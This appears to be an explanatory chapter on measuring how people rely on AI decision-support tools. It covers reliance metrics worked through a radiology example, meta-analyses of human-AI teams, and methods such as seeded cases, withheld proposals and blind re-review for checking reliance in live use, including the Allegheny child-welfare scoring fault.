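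To check whether giving a first answer affects the final decision, researchers can randomly assign some participants to see the proposal immediately and compare the two groups' final decisions. The heart-sound study made this comparison, but with too few participants to rule out a sizeable difference.

### The eight combinations

The first answer, the proposal and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. The table shows them for the running example, in which the tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans. The radiologist alone is right on 800, and her errors are independent of the tool's. She never changes her answer when the tool gives the same one.

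| First answer | Proposal | Final answer | What happened | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | She kept a right answer that the tool shared | 720 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | She abandoned a right answer that the tool shared | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | She corrected her error after seeing the proposal | 135 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She kept her error despite the proposal | 45 |
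| Right | Wrong | Right | She kept her right answer against the proposal | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She gave up her right answer for the proposal | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | She found the right answer although both had been wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | She kept an error that the tool shared | 20 |

She switches to the correct answer on 135 of the 180 scans where only the tool is right, and keeps her correct answer on 40 of the 80 where only she is right. Including the 720 scans where both are right, she makes 895 correct final decisions.

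Researchers use three sets of terms for these outcomes. When a person corrects their own error after seeing a correct AI proposal, some call it "appropriate reliance", some "correct AI reliance", and others "beneficial over-reliance". Readers comparing studies therefore have to check the definitions.

The eight combinations also hide some differences when there are more than two possible answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a person working with an AI can reach an answer that neither proposed at first. For example, a doctor might first think of pneumonia, see the AI propose heart failure, and settle on a blood clot in the lung. If the clot is the right diagnosis, the case falls into the second-to-last row of the table, and the wrong proposal may have helped by making the doctor think again.

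### What each measure counts

The common measures of reliance are fractions calculated from these eight counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement rate and the switch fraction. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

| Measure | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the proposal, out of all decisions | 915 / 1,000 = 91.5% |
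| Switch fraction | Decisions switched to the proposal, out of all initial disagreements | 175 / 260 = 67% |
| Overreliance | Wrong proposals followed, out of all wrong proposals | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | Own wrong answers corrected after a right proposal, out of all own wrong answers that met a right proposal | 135 / 180 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | Own right answers kept against a wrong proposal, out of all own right answers that met a wrong proposal | 40 / 80 = 50% |

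Neither the agreement rate nor the switch fraction distinguishes right proposals from wrong ones. Overreliance does, but 20 of the 60 wrong proposals that the radiologist followed were for scans she had already misread. Relative self-reliance excludes those 20 and covers only scans that she had read correctly before she saw a wrong proposal.

Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements with the AI. For the radiologist this gives 40 / 260, or 15%, so two studies could report 60% and 15% overreliance for identical behaviour.

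The two relative measures are the switching rates from the earlier model for choosing a threshold. Relative AI reliance is *s*, the chance of switching to a right proposal, and relative self-reliance is 1 − *w*, the chance of resisting a wrong one. Together they determine the result in the running example:

Right final decisions = 720 + 180 × (relative AI reliance) + 80 × (relative self-reliance)

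A control can improve one measure of reliance and worsen the other. In an online experiment with 126 people who classified images, *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that showing explanations alongside confidence scores raised relative self-reliance but lowered relative AI reliance. Participants resisted wrong proposals more often but also accepted useful corrections less often. Reporting only the first result would make the explanations look like a clear success.

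Combining results for right and wrong advice into one score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations apparently made people somewhat more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong, which raises the overall score whenever most of the advice is right.

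The two relative measures together do not show whether the decisions turned out well. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) argues that they describe how a person used the AI, and that researchers must separately measure whether performance held up when the AI was wrong. Suppose the tool deteriorates until it is right on only 600 of 1,000 scans, while the radiologist's measures stay at 75% and 50%. She and the tool are both right on 480 scans, only the tool is right on 120, and only she is right on 320. She decides correctly on all 480 scans in the first group, 75% of the second (90) and 50% of the third (160). Her total is 730 right decisions, 70 fewer than she would make alone. With the original tool, the same habits gave her 95 more right decisions than she would have made alone.

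Relative self-reliance is also hard to measure precisely. If a radiologist reads 40 scans in a study and the tool makes errors at its usual rate, she will answer correctly and then see a wrong proposal only about three times. Even 1,000 scans provide 80 such cases, and a result of 40 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 61%. Researchers therefore often add wrong proposals, but people who see an error in every second or third case may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

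### Relying too much or on the wrong proposals

The radiologist made 895 right decisions and the tool made 900, which suggests that she should rely on the tool more. But 60 of her 105 errors came from following wrong proposals, which suggests that she should rely on it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to this contradiction. They resolve it by separating how often a person follows the tool from which proposals the person follows.

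They define the reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. With two possible answers, this is the same as the switch fraction, so the radiologist's level is 175 out of 260 disagreements. They then compare four results:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the tool or always keeping one's own answer. Here it is 900 right decisions.
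- The benchmark, *R*, is what an ideal decision maker would achieve by choosing between the two answers case by case. This person knows how likely each answer is to be right, given the information available.
- The restricted benchmark, *R*ᵐ, is what the ideal decision maker would achieve if forced to follow the tool as often as the real person did, in 175 disagreements.
- The actual performance, *B*, is 895.

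The difference *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from relying on the tool too much or too little. The difference *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from failing to tell good proposals from bad ones, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

The result depends on what information the ideal decision maker has. Suppose they know the radiologist's first answer, the tool's answer and confidence, and how often the radiologist and the tool are each right at each confidence level. In the earlier example with four confidence groups, the tool gave at least 90% confidence to 800 scans. When the two disagree on these scans, the tool is right in about 154 cases and the radiologist in about 26. When they disagree on the 100 scans with 80% confidence, each is right in 16 cases. When they disagree on the 100 scans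 with 52% confidence, the radiologist is right in about 38 cases and the tool in about 10.

The ideal decision maker would therefore follow the tool when its confidence is at least 90% and keep the radiologist's answer when it is 52%. Either choice is equally good at 80%. This policy settles 208 of the 260 disagreements correctly and gives 928 right decisions in total. Requiring the decision maker to follow the tool in exactly 175 disagreements would barely change the result, because the best policy can follow it in as few as 179. The table compares this result with those under two other assumptions.

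| What the ideal decision maker knows about each scan | Benchmark (*R*) | Restricted benchmark (*R*ᵐ) | Loss from the reliance level | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 900 | 867 | 33 | −28 |
| The two answers and the tool's confidence | 928 | 926 | 2 | 31 |
| Which answer is right | 980 | 975 | 5 | 80 |

In the middle row, the radiologist follows the tool about as often as she should, but on the wrong scans. Helping her recognise scans where the tool is weak could gain about 31 correct decisions, while telling her to trust it slightly more would gain about two at best.

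The ideal decision maker sees only the two answers and cannot tell one disagreement from another, so it has to choose the 175 proposals to follow at random. The radiologist does better than that, which makes her discrimination loss negative. The framework does not allow a negative loss, because it assumes that the ideal decision maker has at least as much information as the real one. Her negative loss shows that this assumption was too strict and that she must have learned something from the scans themselves.

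The last row assumes perfect hindsight, which no radiologist has. Estimates from real experiments can accidentally come close to assuming the same when nearly every case is unique, because the data then contain only one outcome per case, and the calculation treats that outcome as if an ideal decision maker could have predicted it. Guo and colleagues use such an estimate as an upper bound and obtain a lower bound by grouping similar cases. They report that their conclusions held with either bound.

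Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments, which changed how the results were interpreted. In one of them, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law school admission test questions with AI help and scored higher than both the AI alone and unaided people. Adding explanations didn't improve scores further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants relied on the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answers.

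In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision maker gained little by adding the human answers to the AI's. Participants therefore had almost no chance of beating the AI. Researchers can avoid running an experiment that cannot show what they are looking for by first calculating the baseline and the benchmark from a pilot study.

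The third reanalysis, of a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, concerns the weakness of the two-step design. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other saw it after giving their own answer. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a more appropriate reliance level but were slightly worse at telling which predictions to follow. If so, answering first changed how people used the AI even though their accuracy stayed about the same, and a two-step study would not describe how people behave when they see the proposal immediately.

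Guo and colleagues measure losses in points or money, so a hospital could give missed tumours more weight than false alarms. Their method covers only a choice between the person's answer and the tool's. It doesn't cover a pathologist who sees the tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 45%, or a doctor who arrives at a third diagnosis.

### Better than the person, the tool or both

Researchers also need a standard of success. They can ask whether a person with a tool decides better than the person alone, better than the tool alone, or better than both. In the running example, the radiologist makes 895 right decisions with the tool, compared with 800 for the radiologist alone and 900 for the tool alone, so the result meets only the first standard.

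Either of the first two standards can make a poor combination look good. If the deteriorated tool is right on 600 scans and the radiologist using it is right on 730, she beats the tool, but she would have been right on 800 without it. Comparing the combination with both the radiologist alone and the tool alone is the only standard that shows, in every example, that one of them would have been more accurate alone.

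*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) interprets the framework by Schemmer and colleagues as the strictest of these standards, under which reliance is appropriate only if the human and the AI together outperform either one alone. By this standard, the radiologist needs more than 900 right decisions. If she still corrects 135 of her own errors, she must keep at least 46 of her 80 right answers that the tool contradicts, six more than she does now.

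In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that researchers should always include a comparison with the AI alone, because people now often make very good systems less accurate by correcting them. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists identified a form of lung cancer with about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for an AI. It suggests people override such systems because they want to contribute, underestimate the system and trust human judgment more. It still advises against removing people from the decision, partly because that would give up the chance of doing better than the AI.

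Where law or ethics rules out automation, an organisation can decide whether to use the tool by comparing the accuracy of people using it with that of people working alone. Comparing people using the tool with the tool alone then shows how much accuracy the organisation gives up by keeping a person in charge.

Researchers can also score "better than both" in two ways, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) does. They can count the participants who beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's, or they can average each participant's margin over the higher of those two accuracies. Suppose six of ten radiologists each make five more right decisions than the tool, and the other four each make 20 fewer. Most of the radiologists beat the tool, but on average they make five fewer right decisions than it does.

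In that experiment, every version of the AI was right 66% of the time, but the versions differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. More participants beat both standards when the AUC was higher, and an increase of 0.1 in the AUC went with a gain of about two percentage points in the average margin. So two equally accurate tools can differ in how useful they are to the person who decides.

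### The meta-analyses of human-AI combinations

The broadest evidence on these standards comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Each result is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If radiologists' scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points, a *g* of 0.2 would be a difference of one point.

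| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
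| The same, creation tasks such as writing | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people made better decisions with AI than without it, but the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done even better alone. The running example shows the same pattern. Whether the AI gave an explanation or showed its confidence made no significant difference to the average.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

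A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people's errors are independent of the AI's and that people keep their right answers when the AI agrees. To reach the reported totals, participants must have ended up with the right answer on about 60% of the hotel reviews, and about 86% of the bird images, where only the person or only the AI was right. Always following the AI would have given the right answer on 69% of those hotel reviews.

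The average does not predict the result of any particular tool, because almost all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the gain over people alone may be smaller than 0.64. Most experiments scored overall accuracy, which gives all errors equal weight even though some do more harm than others.

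Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second comparison used only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

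In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, and studies with explanations found larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these patterns exploratory because studies with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. AI agents searched for the studies, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent rechecked a sample of the decisions to include or exclude a paper after reading it in full, and agreed with 83% of them. It disagreed only when it could not get the full text. The agreement with the 2024 result is reassuring because the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

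In some experiments, people working with AI do beat both standards. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of people and the model working separately. This gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Everyone, with or without the language model, also had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm, so the experiment measures what the model added to an existing tool.

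### Novices and simulated tools

Much of this evidence comes from people who do not make such decisions at work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online and paid per task. They classified birds, solved mazes or judged loan applications. In about 45% of the studies, the task had no connection to the participants' expertise.

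This could bias the results in either direction. Novices know little that would help them spot a wrong proposal, so they may follow more of them than a radiologist would. But they risk nothing by overriding the tool, whereas a radiologist may fear blame. In the 2026 meta-analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which suggests that experiments with them may underestimate how much a tool would help professionals. The experiments with radiologists and physicians described earlier provide more relevant evidence, but they were usually small.

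Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated tool, meaning the researchers wrote the proposals or chose in advance which ones would be wrong. Simulation lets them show everyone the same errors and include enough wrong proposals to measure relative self-reliance. But it can't show whether people would notice a real tool's errors, which often follow a pattern that people could learn. If researchers scatter the errors at random, participants have no pattern to learn, and even a careful one will seem unable to tell good proposals from bad.

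Raees and Papangelis also found that most studies use fixed measures of reliance and rarely track how reliance changes over time. Such studies would miss people who gradually stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

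## Checking reliance in live use

Unlike researchers in a controlled study, a hospital that uses a tool every day learns late or never which proposals were wrong, so it cannot calculate overreliance from its ordinary records. It has to decide in advance what to store and create some cases in which it knows the answer. There is little experience to draw on, because studies of decision support in actual use are still few, as Meyer (2024) notes in *Doing AI*. Meyer cites a review in which clinicians used such tools in only 34.2% of the events where they could have, so an organisation can't assume that people look at the proposals its software offers.

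### What organisations say about checking

The easiest way to check reliance is to ask users about it. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 84% of 700 businesses that used AI reported "significant" (67%) or "some" (17%) human input or checking of its outputs. Another 10% reported a little, and 2% none.

Between February and May 2025, the interviewers called businesses and asked for the person responsible for technology, who may not know what colleagues do with each output. The answers also don't show how many outputs anyone checked or how many errors they found. In follow-up interviews, most businesses told DSIT that they always reviewed outputs, but they usually left this to whoever had used the tool, and only a few had a specific procedure. Since 85% of the AI users had tools that process or generate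 text, much of this checking was probably proofreading.

Staff may not check outputs as their employer requires. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruitment tool marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. This employer could truthfully report in a survey that its staff must check all outputs, so an organisation also needs records of what its staff do. The case study doesn't show that the 84% is false, because the two sources cover different organisations.

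### What to record for each case

| Record | Use in a later check |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the tool received them and as the person saw them | Finding missing or wrong data |
| Proposal as shown, with any confidence figure, warning or explanation | Knowing what could have influenced the decision |
| Tool version and settings | Comparing results before and after an update |
| First answer, if the person gave one | Separating agreement from giving in |
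| Time spent, and whether the person opened the proposal and the evidence | Choosing cases to investigate |
| Final decision | Counting agreements and overrides |
| Reason for an override | Finding patterns in the tool's errors |
| Eventual outcome, its date and its source | Telling right decisions from wrong ones |

Few organisations keep all the records needed to check reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) points out that field data on judges and physicians lack traces such as the time they spent on explanations. Researchers can see what these professionals decided but not how they reached those decisions.

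Reasons for overrides can reveal a fault early. If 30 radiologists in a month write that the tool ignored an earlier scan, the hospital knows to check how the tool uses earlier scans. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, tells organisations to log overrides with the reasons. The hospital can require a short reason in a random sample of all cases, accepted or overridden, and make it optional in the rest, so that overriding isn't more work than accepting.

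### Agreement rates and review times

The easiest figure to calculate from such a log is the agreement rate. In the running example, 900 of 1,000 proposals are right, and the radiologist agrees with 915 and overrides 85. Suppose that *y* of the 85 overrides correct a wrong proposal. The other 85 − *y* reject a right one. The number of right final decisions is then

(900 − (85 − *y*)) + *y* = 815 + 2*y*

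Since *y* can range from 0 to 85, an agreement rate of 91.5% is compatible with anything from 815 to 985 right decisions. The radiologist's actual 895 corresponds to *y* = 40. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would call 40 of her overrides corrective and the other 45 detrimental, but the override rate combines the two.

A change in the override rate can also have several causes. If overrides rise from 85 to 120 per 1,000 scans, the tool may have become worse, the staff may have become more suspicious, or the hospital may have started to see harder cases. The rise is still a reason to investigate.

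Very short review times can also have several explanations. A radiologist who approves a proposal after five seconds may not have looked at the scan. But the scan may have been easy, she may have read it earlier on another screen, or the software may have counted only the time spent in its own window.

Court records show how hard such times are to interpret. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor wins because the debtor never responds. They estimate that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. A case has about 55 pages of documents, and law students trained by the researchers took 14 minutes for the same kind of review. The gap suggests that the attorneys skip something, but the students were less experienced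 and had to record an answer for every part of every requirement.

To find out whether fast approvals are less accurate, the hospital could take 50 of the fastest and 50 slower ones of similar difficulty, and ask another radiologist to read both sets without knowing which is which. If the fast set contains many more errors, the hospital has evidence of a problem. It should not punish staff for short times alone, because they would learn to leave scans open while they do something else.

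### Outcomes that arrive late or only for some cases

The hospital could instead wait and compare each decision with what turns out to be true. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. The radiologist recalls 100 patients, and biopsies find tumours in 40 of them within weeks. The other ten tumours are among the 900 patients she sent home. After a month, the hospital's records contain 60 false alarms and no missed tumours. A manager who acted on these records might tell radiologists to recall fewer patients, although the worst errors have not been discovered yet. Some of the ten patients will seek care for symptoms after a year or two, perhaps at another hospital.

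In other fields, some of the outcomes needed to check a proposal are never known. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and an employer does not learn how a rejected candidate would have performed. A decision can also change the outcome. If social workers visit a family with a high risk score and the child stays safe, the score may have been wrong, or the visit may have prevented harm.

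An organisation can find some of the outcomes it would otherwise miss by using a source that does not depend on its own decisions. A regional cancer registry, for example, also lists patients whom the hospital sent home. The hospital should compare cases with equally long follow-up. Otherwise, last month's decisions will look better than last year's only because their errors have had less time to surface. The hospital also has to keep its logs until the outcomes are known. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for a tumour that appears after two years.

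### Seeded cases

A seeded case removes the wait, because the hospital knows the answer before anyone reads the scan. The ICO lists a related exercise, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, among the options organisations should consider. In the hospital, it could work like this:

1. The hospital picks old scans whose diagnosis later tests confirmed, and removes the patients' identities.
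2. It attaches a wrong proposal to each, preferably a mistake that the tool really made.
3. It places the scans in the normal queue and marks them as tests only where the radiologist cannot see it.
4. When she enters her decision, the software stops it before it can book a biopsy, send a letter or enter a patient's record.
5. The software stores the decision and tells her that the scan was a test.

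The fourth step prevents harm, so the hospital should try out the block before it plants the first case, and someone should check every day that no test result has left the system. Using old scans adds a second protection, because a patient still waiting for a result could go untreated if the hospital falsified the proposal for their scan and the block failed. Some of the old scans should carry correct proposals. Otherwise, a radiologist who recognises an old scan would know to reject its proposal.

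Airports have long used planted tests. Threat image projection software inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the security officer learns at once whether she caught the item. Under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. The officers have no AI proposal to accept or reject, so these tests measure general vigilance rather than reliance on AI.

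*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the planted items on average. The researchers then asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the test images. After correcting for the share of missed items in the sample, they found that the officers considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

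Unrealistic items are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the officers would catch. The score can still help compare officers, because those who detect more planted items also do better in a separate certification test. A hospital would face the same problem if it tested staff by attaching "tumour suspected" to scans of obviously healthy lungs. Staff would reject nearly all of these proposals, so the test would overstate how well they catch wrong proposals in real use.

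Planted cases also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people missed more targets when only about 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image and were quicker to answer that there was no target. Airports plant threats partly to counter this effect, but in a hospital that is trying to measure staff behaviour, the change distorts the result. Ten planted errors in 1,000 scans hardly matter if the tool already makes 100 errors, but if it makes only one, they make errors eleven times as common, and staff may become more careful than usual.

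The number of seeded cases determines how precise the result is. To estimate an acceptance rate *p* to within *d* with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating an acceptance rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes 93 cases, and narrowing the margin to five points takes 369. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a training course has lowered the rate from 60% to 50%, the hospital needs about 385 cases before the course and 385 after.

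If one scan in 100 is a test and a radiologist reads 84 scans a day, she needs about 110 working days to complete 93 tests. Twenty radiologists together need about six days, but the result describes only the team, because each of them has seen just four or five seeded errors, too few to judge anyone individually. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If all 20 read the same five test scans, the hospital gets 100 answers about only five errors.

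### Withholding proposals at random

Seeded cases show what people do with wrong proposals, but not whether the tool improves decisions overall. To measure that, the hospital can hide the proposal in a random share of cases, for example one in ten. The software still stores the tool's proposal, but the radiologist decides without seeing it. Later, the hospital compares the accuracy of decisions made with and without the proposal.

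Because the hospital hides proposals at random, the hidden ones are no more doubtful than the others, and both groups contain similar patients. In the running example, the radiologist would be right on 80% of the scans without a proposal and 89.5% of those with one. The hospital would need about 220 scans with confirmed diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It should note on the screen that the proposal was hidden at random, because clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may have taken a missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing.

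During the test, for every 100 patients whose scans the radiologist reads alone, nine or ten more get a wrong decision than would have with the tool. That is hard to justify once the tool's benefit is clear, but until then the hospital does not know which group of patients is better off.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a test, a trial with 4,681 cases in an American child-protection service. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of the child entering foster care. They opened it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The hospital records included children whose families nobody had investigated,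 so the comparison did not depend on the teams' decisions.

With the score, the teams investigated more of the children who were likely to come to harm, even though they investigated the same share of families overall and no more of the children with high scores. Measuring only how often the teams agreed with the score would therefore have missed the benefit. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that the score drew attention to information the tool lacked, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The trial measured the overall effect of access to the score, so it can't show how often the teams followed a misleading one.

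### Blind re-review

When outcomes are missing, the hospital can have a second expert judge a sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's proposal or the first radiologist's decision. The second expert should get the same information the first radiologist had and enough time to use it. Later test results should go in a separate comparison, because nobody could have known them at the time.

Debtors respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court, so hardly anyone points out the court's errors. Worledge and colleagues had law students re-review 188 cases that the creditor had won. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. Court staff had made these decisions without AI, so the results don't measure reliance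 on a tool, but they show how many errors can build up when few people report them.

The second opinion can also be wrong. Two students reviewing the same case agreed on 88% to 100% of the answers, depending on the requirement, so the researchers collected three reviews of each case and took the majority view. A radiologist who re-reads a scan may miss the same faint tumour as her colleague, and they would then record a wrong decision as right.

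The sample has to include cases in which the first person agreed with the tool. In the running example, a hospital that re-reviewed only the 85 overrides could find the 45 right proposals that the radiologist rejected, but none of the 60 wrong ones that she followed. Those 60 are among the 915 agreements, and a random sample of 100 agreements would contain six or seven of them. If the hospital found seven, it could conclude only that the 915 agreements contain between 30 and 125 errors. It could get a better estimate for the same effort by re-reviewing more of the proposals in which the tool had little confidence and weighting the results to match the full set of cases.

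### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

A fault in a live tool sometimes tests people's reliance on it in a way that no organisation would on purpose. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some families had received scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen up to December 2017 with the scores correct data would have produced.

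The workers partly compensated for the errors. The software flagged the highest-risk calls for "mandatory" investigation, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen the right families to investigate.

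The workers had not ignored the tool. They investigated 58% of the calls that deserved the mandatory flag before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught errors partly because they heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so workers hired later might catch fewer errors.

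The study is good evidence that experienced people can correct a faulty tool in real work, but the correction was incomplete. More than half of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated, and below the highest scores the workers showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high. Most of the scoring errors were small. The researchers also treated the recalculated score as correct, although it is only an estimate of risk. Because they examined past decisions, they could not test which working conditions had helped the workers correct the tool.

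The analysis was possible only because the county had stored the scores as displayed. The researchers could not recreate the fault afterwards, so storing only the inputs and a copy of the model would not have been enough.

### Finding a failing tool in pooled records

The call workers corrected many individual scores without exposing the fault that made the scores wrong. Such corrections may hide a fault, because fewer cases end badly enough to prompt an inquiry. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the zeros if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might then have stopped consulting the original records.

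A person who sees only her own cases is unlikely to notice a moderate decline in a tool's accuracy, even without the self-doubt that the physicians in the heart-sound study seem to have felt. Suppose the scan tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A radiologist who records her own answer first, and is right on 80% of scans alone, would disagree with the tool on 26% of scans before the decline and 32% after it. If she reads 50 scans a week, her weekly disagreements would rise from 13 to 16 on average, a difference that chance alone often produces.

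Twenty such radiologists together read 1,000 scans a week and would disagree with the tool about 320 times instead of 260. Chance would usually move this total by about 14, so the hospital could spot a jump of 60 within a week without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. Final decisions give a weaker signal, with overrides rising from 85 to 120, and that signal disappears if staff respond to the extra disagreements by deferring to the tool more often.

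The hospital should also break the figures down by site, scanner, tool version and patient group. A fault that affects one scanner in 20 hardly changes the total but would be obvious in that scanner's figures. Disagreement can also rise because of new staff or a different mix of patients, and the breakdown may help to rule out these causes.

Two further checks examine the tool without involving its users. The hospital can run every new version on the same set of confirmed cases to see whether the model has become worse. This check would have missed the Allegheny fault, because the model was sound and only the live data were wrong. To catch that kind of fault, an organisation has to compare live inputs with the tool's training data. Checking how often each input was zero would probably have revealed the broken queries quickly.

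### What should follow a bad result

An organisation should decide what counts as a bad result before it sees any results, because a manager under pressure can explain away almost any figure. The ICO expects organisations to document the sampling method, the target accuracy and the acceptable error rate, and to report the results to senior management. It also suggests having a fallback for when the tool fails, such as returning to manual work while developers repair it.

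The first response depends on which figure changed. If disagreements rise sharply at one site, the hospital should suspect the tool or its data, and can withhold proposals there while it investigates. If the tool is as accurate as before but staff accept more seeded errors, the more likely causes are the caseload, a lack of training, or a habit of approving proposals because the tool is usually right. If one reviewer's decisions differ sharply from her colleagues', the hospital should first check whether she gets harder cases and then re-review a sample of her work.

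Turning the tool off can lead to more wrong decisions. If the radiologist keeps switching to right and wrong proposals at the same rates as before, she gets about 840 of 1,000 scans right with a tool that is 80% accurate, compared with 800 alone. She would do better without the tool only if its accuracy fell below about 73%, the threshold calculated earlier. The hospital also needs enough staff to read the scans manually, which takes about 83 hours per 1,000 scans at five minutes each.

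The hospital must also revisit past decisions. It can use the log to find cases that passed through the faulty version and re-review those in which a wrong proposal would do the most harm, starting with patients whom the tool cleared. Radiologists need to know what went wrong so that they don't keep trusting the faulty version or distrust the repaired one. Before showing proposals again, the hospital should repeat the check that exposed the problem, using seeded cases that the staff have not seen.
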